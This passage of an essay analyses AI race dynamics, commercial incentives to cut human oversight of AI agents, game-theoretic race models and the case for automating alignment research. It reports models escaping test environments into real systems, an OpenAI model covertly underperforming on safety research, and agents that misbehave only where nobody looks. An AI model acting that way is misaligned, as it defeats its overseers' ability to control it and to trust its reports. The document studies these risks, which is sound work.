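Commitments like these can give Anthropic a reason to drop human review, even though it owes the money either way, because they make any loss of growth more dangerous. A company with few fixed costs can survive a slow year, but one with large bills due every month may not. The commitments also make reviewers scarce relative to computing power. Once a company has paid for the chips, running another agent costs little extra, while another reviewer still costs a full salary. The more computing power each employee has, the more of it can end up waiting for that employee's approval.

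Anthropic is not currently short of money. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It can also use chips to serve customers while a research project waits for approval. So the commitments probably do not force it to drop any particular human review today. They matter more in a long slowdown, which would put at risk the growth Anthropic needs to pay for them.

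Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). The plan is compatible with this condition, because AI systems could do nearly all the work of building their successors while people supervised. But the supervisors would then be the slowest part of the process, and the company would have more to gain from removing them than at any earlier stage.

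### Commercial reasons to keep people checking

There is a good case that ordinary business pressures protect human oversight. Companies do not want agents that delete their databases, invent figures in their accounts or insult their customers. They will stop paying a developer whose agents keep doing these things, and they may sue it. Insurers can charge more to firms with poor controls, and news of one bad failure can cost a developer far more than years of careful checking. On this view, a company that cuts too much review will soon find out, and no regulator has to know in advance which checks matter.

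The limits of current AI support this case. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, which makes human oversight "that much more valuable". Anthropic halved its productivity forecasts after accounting for how often Claude fails in real use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, found that people still made most of the planning decisions, and that Claude did more work per instruction for users with more expertise. If people who understand the work get more out of agents, a company has a reason other than safety to keep those people.

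Human judgement is still valuable inside Anthropic too. The company tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher. As a control, it took 127 moments when the researcher's choice had already been strong, and Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. A company that took people out of such decisions would often get worse research, and would itself be harmed by it.

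Direct evidence on whether buyers pay extra for human oversight is scarce, and the indirect evidence is mixed. City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn't caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing* reports the company's view that the need for oversight, along with legal constraints and technical difficulties, may hold back business adoption for years. Buyers who wait until they can supervise an AI system properly give up some of its benefits to keep control. But researchers who studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). People can delegate a task and still check the result, so this does not prove that they gave up oversight, but it does suggest that high stakes alone do not stop people from handing work over.

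Anthropic's hiring is another indirect sign. Its managers now give more weight to judgement and autonomy and less to technical expertise, so the company evidently pays for people who can tell good work from bad. It has also cut the junior share of its technical hires from 27% to 9%. Hochstein worries that if the whole industry does this, it will eventually run out of senior engineers, because they all start as junior ones. A company that saves money this way can hope to hire experienced reviewers from elsewhere later, but that won't work if every other company does the same.

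Even customers who value oversight can reward only the oversight they can see. A bank that buys an AI agent can test it, demand an approval step and cancel the contract if the agent makes mistakes. It cannot easily tell how many transcripts the developer's staff read during training. Customers therefore press much harder for oversight of how AI products are used than of how they are built, though a mistake in building a model can affect every product that uses it.

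Liability and insurance also have limits. A victim who sues has to show who caused the harm, and can collect only what the company and its insurers can pay. Insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and there is none for a disaster that has never happened. Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The commercial penalty for weak oversight therefore depends heavily on the kind of harm.

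| Harm | Who would notice | Likely penalty for the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent's faulty change takes a service offline | Customers, within minutes | Refunds and lost business |
| An agent leaks a client's records | The client or a regulator, perhaps months later | Lawsuits, higher premiums and a worse reputation |
| An agent passes a hidden flaw to the next model | Possibly nobody | None until the flaw does visible damage |
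| An accident does more harm than the company could pay for | Everyone | At most the value of the company |

Checks that a company keeps for commercial reasons can still catch some of the more dangerous problems. An engineer checking that a change will not break the billing system might also notice that it switches off a monitor. How much protection this gives depends on how a misaligned agent behaves. If the agent is generally clumsy, it will annoy customers and the developer will have to fix it. If it does excellent work nearly all the time and misbehaves only where nobody is likely to look, customers will be happy with it and the company will have a strong commercial reason to give it more work.

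## Why would a developer that fears the danger still race?

A developer that fears the danger may still race because it expects its rivals to race whatever it does. It would then lose the lead by holding back, and the world would be only a little safer. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Less than a week before the article appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

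Race dynamics are the pressures that push competitors to take more risk than they would alone because each wants to be first. A company with no rivals would still have financial reasons to cut human review, and race dynamics add to them. Researchers have mostly studied race dynamics with mathematical models, which can show what a developer would have to believe and want for racing to be the sensible choice, though they cannot prove why any real company acts as it does.

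### A race that a less careful team can win

Armstrong and colleagues imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works as intended with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

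μ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, and a team that drops every precaution gains only one point. If μ is 0.1, the least careful team nearly always wins.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

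Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by e, but only if the AI is safe, which has probability s. The gain is ε × se/μ.
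- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The cost is ε/n.

At the equilibrium these are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne), or 1 if μ/(ne) is more than 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. Extra teams add danger because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness hurts it less often, while the advantage it gets from a small cut in safety stays the same.

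No team in the model wants this result. If two teams both started at complete safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But if one lowered its safety level to about 0.82, it would win two thirds of the time and expect a payoff of about 0.54. The other team's best reply would be to lower its own safety level to about 0.70. The first would then go down to about 0.62, and both would continue towards a safety level of 0.5, where each expects a payoff of only 0.25.

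Now suppose that all capabilities are public, and that the most capable team leads the next by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to go just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will stay behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1,

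because this is as careful as it can be without losing.

With two teams and μ = e = 1, the average lead and the winner's average safety level are both one third when the teams' positions are public, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. Teams that don't know their positions are more careful because each might already be ahead, in which case cutting safety would add risk for nothing. A team that knows it leads by only 0.1 knows it must be very careless to win. A lead of more than 0.5 would let it be more careful than a team that doesn't know its position, but only one race in four produces such a lead. As long as μ is no larger than e, making all positions public adds exactly as much danger as adding another team to a race where no team knows any position, including its own.

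Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

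Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the danger if they are ignorant and cuts it from 67% to 42% if they are well informed. The most alarming results assume that a team considers a competitor's safe success as bad as a disaster, which seems too extreme for most AI companies. The head of a company that lost the race would lose money and status, but would presumably still prefer a rival's safe AI to a catastrophe.

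### How well the safety level describes oversight

Like a higher safety level, human oversight takes time. A developer that stops reading transcripts and waiting for approvals can move faster, but it takes on more risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this tradeoff more directly by having each developer choose how much its AI may do independently. In the model, more independence makes the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe.

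Unlike real developers, a team in the 2013 model knows exactly how much risk each precaution removes. People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts a week, and nobody can say how much safer the company would be if they read 500. So a developer might cut far more oversight than a well-informed team would, or keep checks that do nothing.

Cutting oversight also doesn't always help a developer win. A company that stopped consulting its best researchers would often do worse research, so competition gives it a reason to keep consulting them. The model fits checks that slow the work and rarely improve it much better, such as reading thousands of harmless transcripts to find a dangerous one.

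The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in the real race a developer in fourth place could also lose control of its agents. And it assumes that some team always builds the AI, so it cannot show whether the teams would agree to wait.

### More rivals, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

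They also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an invented example of how this can be rational, five firms are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. To each firm, winning is worth 200 and a catastrophe is worth -100. A firm that withdrew would give up its chance of winning but still face a 38% chance of catastrophe, because the other four would carry on.

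- A firm that stays in expects 0.6 × 1/5 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = −16.
- A firm that withdraws expects −0.38 × 100 = −38.

Each firm stays in the race, though all five would be better off if nobody raced. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This explains how a chief executive can sincerely warn about AI and still spend billions on building it.

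*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that a catastrophe that would hit every competitor has no effect on each one's decision. That is true only if a competitor's own choice does not change the odds of catastrophe. In the example, a firm that withdraws lowers the risk by two percentage points. This is worth 2 to the firm, much less than the 24 it gives up by losing its chance to win. But if withdrawing would cut the risk from 40% to 10%, the reduction would be worth 30 and the firm should withdraw. The argument is therefore weakest for the leader, whose conduct probably affects the odds most.

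The 2026 model's policy results are mixed. Mergers can help by reducing the number of competitors, and a cautious public project can help too, partly because private firms may respond by being more careful. Limits on computing power can backfire. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down as well.

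It is unclear whether more competitors mean more danger. In Polborn's 2025 model, two rivals are the worst case, because each additional player makes it less likely that a small increase in recklessness will decide who wins. But Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that this holds only if the benefit of winning is smaller than the harm a player would suffer in a catastrophe. If the benefit is larger, a third player increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also find exceptions. Extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. So the number of AI companies is a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows what they stand to gain and how they use their resources.

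In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of rivalry. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

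The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan asks why labs would go that fast if the scenario were right. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience for profit and each lab's indifference to harm that falls on the others explain why a lab might refuse a delay that lowered the hazard by up to 0.0075, about a tenth as much. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for first place, and sets the strength of that contest so that the labs choose the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce that speed, without measuring its actual strength. Labs that thought the danger was much smaller than 75% might go just as fast.

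Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about commitments by a single firm. The two results are compatible, because a careful lab can make its rivals somewhat more careful and still lose a lot by it.

### Whether rivals could agree to stop

Whether two developers that both want to slow down can do so depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Reassurance doesn't help there, because a developer that knew its rival was holding back would race to take advantage. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

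Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They point out that a race could start a war, end in loss of control, or give a few people so much power that democracy would not survive in the winning country. Even a state that raced alone would gain little. They illustrate this with payoffs for each side:

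| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. These payoffs are only illustrative, and if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

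AI companies probably face a stronger temptation to race than the states in this table. A company that got ahead while its competitors waited would not risk an invasion, and could make enormous profits. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in anyone's self-interest, partly because when one competitor races, the others become more likely to race too. That is a good reason for a leader not to start racing, but it matters less once everyone is already doing so.

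A LessWrong post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, works out when the temptation disappears. Let W be the value of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe, and q the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes one. If both sides pause, each gets zero. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than zero when

q > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a trust dilemma once the probability of catastrophe, q, is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The harm from losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, which concerns only what a developer would do if its rival were not building. But a developer that dreads losing will need more confidence that its rival will stop before it stops too.

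One commenter objected that the people in charge might value winning much more than this. A leader who expected superintelligence to save them from dying of old age might think winning is about as good as a catastrophe is bad, which would make the threshold 50%. The threshold depends on how the decision-maker weighs winning against catastrophe, and most of the public would probably weigh them very differently.

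Developers also disagree about q, so the same race can be a trust dilemma for one and a prisoner's dilemma for another. Suppose two chief executives both think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. One puts the risk at 20% and would pause if the other did. The other puts it at 2% and would use the pause to get ahead. Inspectors could show the first executive what the second was doing, but they could not make the second want to stop. Similarly, in Polborn's model, the player who most wants to win alone determines how much restraint the group can sustain. The rest match that player's recklessness because being more careful on their own would not make them safer.

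*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and a firm whose AI capabilities get ahead of it exposes both firms to disaster. The firms always end up racing when the risk is low, and always end up slowing down enough for safety work to keep up when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, and which one they get depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

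Firms in the model will race even when the risk is disturbingly high. Suppose that profits grow 30% a year if both firms race and 15% a year if both keep to the pace of safety research. Both firms then prefer racing together to pacing together unless racing brings a risk of disaster of more than about 15% a year. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. Executives who also cared about everyone else would stop racing at a much lower risk.

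This model also reverses the 2013 result about information. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a large lead before its rival reacts, so breaking an agreement becomes more attractive. The teams in the 2013 model choose once, without responding to each other, so information only lets the leader work out how little room it has for caution. AI companies adjust to each other all the time, which makes the newer result a better guide. But openness could still do harm where no agreement exists, because each developer would see that its competitors are close behind.

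### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a trust dilemma, repeated claims that a race is under way can help start one. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a side that saw a 30% chance of the other holding back would hold back too. If speeches and newspaper articles lowered its estimate to 5%, it would race, and the other side would have good reason to do the same. In a true prisoner's dilemma, such talk would make no difference because both sides would race anyway.

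Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely, and they explored ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of ÓhÉigeartaigh's co-authors, reports that he has since called the idea of a race between the United States and China for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

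The article gives several examples of companies using the story of a race with China for their own ends. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

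These examples show that race talk is useful to the people who spread it, but not that it makes anyone move faster. There is better evidence for that from a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that America's 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it describes how talk of a race would help cause one.

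Advocates of racing usually reply that the rival would race anyway, as the LessWrong post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* explains. If they are right, a developer that stopped talking about a race would gain nothing. But this is a factual claim about the rival, and people who benefit from making it should have to support it.

The critique is weaker for companies than for states. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, and they would be rivals even if nobody called it a race. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh themselves noted in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as research groups competing for a small number of talented people. The rhetoric could still affect how far the companies go, since companies can compete for customers without believing that whoever comes second loses everything.

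### What developers have done under competition

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. The theory would predict this of a company that thinks, as Anthropic does, that pausing alone would achieve little. The removal also shows why voluntary promises may do little to slow a race. A promise can make rivals slow down only if they believe it will last, and a company can change its own policy at any time.

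Anthropic could have had other reasons. It may have found its danger thresholds too hard to measure, or come to think that its models were safer than it once feared. It may also have wanted to avoid publicly breaking a written promise, which would embarrass any company and be worse for one preparing to sell shares. None of these reasons depends on having a rival, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

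Some developers' safety policies take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It added that it would announce any such change and first check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

One sensible argument for such a clause has nothing to do with market share. If a competitor's model will already explain how to make a dangerous virus, a refusal by OpenAI's model protects hardly anyone. The argument does not apply to a developer's oversight of its own agents, because they are no safer to leave unwatched when another company stops monitoring its agents. A developer that relaxed its internal oversight because a rival had done so would be trying to keep up, even if it gave another reason.

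These clauses could also lead all developers to relax their safeguards. If each may do so when another does, one careless release, or even a false rumour of one, could give all of them permission. A condition can also support restraint if a developer promises to hold back as long as the others do. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a way out of a trust dilemma.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026), the most systematic study of company conduct, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its ethics principles, review boards and safety teams, but they lose influence over decisions. The study examines public documents and news reports for evidence of what ethics structures each company had, how much authority they held, how much competition the company faced, whether staff could get a concern acted on, and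 what happened in the end.

Frimpong found that all four companies had visible structures for responsible AI, but that these were often only advisory and could do little to change an important decision when the company was in a hurry. At Google, responsibility was spread over so many departments that nobody had clear authority to settle a dispute. OpenAI lost prominent safety researchers, some of whom questioned how much influence safety work had there. Meta tended to respond to problems after release instead of preventing them. Microsoft had the most developed review process and less visible conflict, so there is little evidence that oversight weakened there.

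The study cannot show that competition caused any of this. Frimpong chose companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over ethics or safety, so the study has no company without competition to compare them with. One researcher did all the coding, from public sources, and acknowledges that these reveal little about what happened inside the companies.

The cases also have other plausible explanations. Google's best-known conflict, over the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, came in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the current rush to release products. Large companies often dislike internal critics even without a strong rival. The 2023 struggle over OpenAI's leadership involved personal trust and the company's unusual structure as well as speed. An advisory ethics board may have had little authority from the start.

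A better test would follow the same review process before and after a strong competitor appeared, and count how often reviewers delayed or changed a release. Companies have these records but have not published them.

Company leaders' recent behaviour is at least consistent with the theory. In September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support soon after Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to help make one possible. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety. Critics of the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh, offer a less flattering explanation, which is that rules could protect the profits of companies that are already ahead. A chief executive could easily have both motives, and either would lead to the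 same public statements.

The companies have so far signed commitments much weaker than those their leaders have called for. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, the accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. The audits may make each lab more careful, but each still has as much to gain as before from getting ahead of the others.

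## How can the wish for safety lead people to hand over control?

People who want AI to be safe can end up giving it more control because they expect the alternatives to be worse. They may help build the most capable systems so that less careful people don't build them first. They may hand alignment research to AI agents because human researchers seem too slow, or rely on an automated reviewer because engineers miss bugs. Any of these decisions can be good, but wanting safety can also make people less suspicious of a decision that is also profitable.

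### The case for a careful developer

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why someone who feared AI would found a company to build it. In his view, the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If many groups can build powerful AI, a careful company might therefore make the world safer by being one of them.

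Amodei expects much of the benefit to come from other developers imitating a careful company, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other developers can adopt the safety methods the company publishes, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

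Amodei also admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also speeds up the field. He believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and that the company has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. He now wants the industry to slow down, but he still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

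An invented example can illustrate the tension. Suppose a careless developer, left to itself, would build powerful AI with a 30% chance of catastrophe. A careful developer then enters the field. It has a 70% chance of finishing first, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does.

- The careful developer contributes 0.7 × 20% = 14 percentage points of risk.
- The careless developer now contributes 0.3 × 30% = 9 points.

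The total falls from 30% to 23%. But if the new rivalry makes both developers hurry, and the hurry adds more than seven points, the careful developer has made the world more dangerous. More generally, entering the field reduces the risk if

wd + r > h

Here w is the careful developer's chance of finishing first, d is how much less risky that developer is than its rival, r is the risk that imitation removes, and h is the risk that haste adds. Amodei's case for the race to the top is, in effect, that r is large.

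Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. That opinion and the view that Anthropic makes the world safer both fit this example. The careful developer is the more likely source of a catastrophe, at 14 points against 9, because it usually finishes first. The world is still safer with it than without it, as long as haste doesn't cancel the gain.

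The argument has no minimum standard of care, which is a problem for human oversight. If the careful developer's risk rose from 20% to 29%, it would still be safer than its rival, and its staff could still think it ought to finish first. Almost any check that slowed the developer down could then look like a threat to safety. People who would refuse to drop human review for profit might agree to drop it for the sake of safety.

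### How far other companies have followed

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, graded nine developers in its AI Safety Index 2026, using public data and information from the companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. These grades probably reflect written policies better than they reflect conduct.

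Evidence that the others are catching up is harder to find. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes companies moving in the other direction. For example, several companies once broadly prohibited military work, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since taken it up. The best recent example of imitation is probably embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own before the White House accord advocated similar steps for the industry. Nobody can observe how the other companies would have behaved without Anthropic, so r could be substantial even though the grades are poor.

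Companies can also copy each other in loosening their safety commitments. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every developer a reason to loosen its commitments further. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral pause commitments could have this effect, whatever the company's reasons.

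Anthropic's greater caution has not prevented it from having the same kind of failure as its rivals. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. These incidents can't settle which company is safer, but they suggest that the difference in safety between the two companies, d, may be smaller than their reputations imply.

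On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It argues that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

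*'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This warning directly challenges the careful-developer argument, because a company that believes it must lead for everyone's sake can use that belief to excuse a great deal.

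The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who want AI to go faster and people who want it to stop presumably have different complaints about Anthropic, so the long list of names is better evidence that many people distrust the company than that its models are dangerous. Max Tegmark also signed, and he chairs the institute that gave Anthropic the highest grade. His signature is consistent with that grade because the safest company in an industry can still be unsafe.

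Ten days later, in an article about Anthropic's split with the safety movement, a company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. The spokesperson repeated the race-to-the-top argument without answering the charge about weakened pledges. Amodei's essay from the same month is a fuller defence because he acknowledges that leading has drawbacks. His promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely is hard to test, because the company itself would make that judgement.

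### Using AI to make AI safe

OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argued in September that developers will need more powerful AI to make future AI safer. Executives at both companies also say that stronger models usually follow users' intentions better, although a stronger model can do more harm when it doesn't.

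The argument is stronger because people have made so little progress on alignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". If human researchers will not solve the problem before much more capable systems arrive, help from AI may be the best hope left. But this would mean giving AI the research that people need to judge whether such a handover is safe.

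In April 2026, Anthropic published what it called the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. The Claude agents had to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. People will face a larger version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

In experiments of this kind, the weak model acts as a teacher. It labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. A student that simply copied its teacher would learn the mistakes too. A better training method helps the student draw on what it already knows, so that it ends up more accurate than its teacher. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

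gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A student that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4%.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

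The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time, and these two were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. But agents cost only $22 an hour, so they can be used to try many more things, which is a large part of their appeal.

It is less certain how well the agents' discoveries work elsewhere. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 454* that their best method recovered 94% of the gap on a new set of mathematics problems but only 47% on coding, which was still twice the human result. Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An unofficial summary, *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, reports an improvement of half a point on a production Claude Sonnet model, too small to distinguish from chance.

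The most likely explanation is that the agents fitted their methods too closely to the test. They spent hundreds of hours finding what raised the score for one pair of small models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on one set of chat data. Some of what they found probably depended on quirks of those models and that data. The coding result fits this explanation, because the method already lost half its effect when only the subject matter had changed.

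The agents could also tell whether they were succeeding, which was an unusual advantage. Anthropic notes in its technical write-up that the task has a gradable outcome, unlike most of today's alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extends the approach to ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and compares the agents with 28 people who had each worked in AI safety for at least a year. It cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and leaves open whether the improvements would survive further large-scale training on other tasks.

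### Research that is hard to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of agents studies how to align the next. The plan draws on several earlier proposals, including Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* At every step, the agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal).

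Such a plan could obviously fail if the agents sabotaged the work or if nobody found a solution. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Bowkis and colleagues set these possibilities aside and focus on mistakes that nobody notices. A team can refuse to release a model it knows it has failed to align, but it will go ahead if a mistaken safety assessment convinces it that the model is safe.

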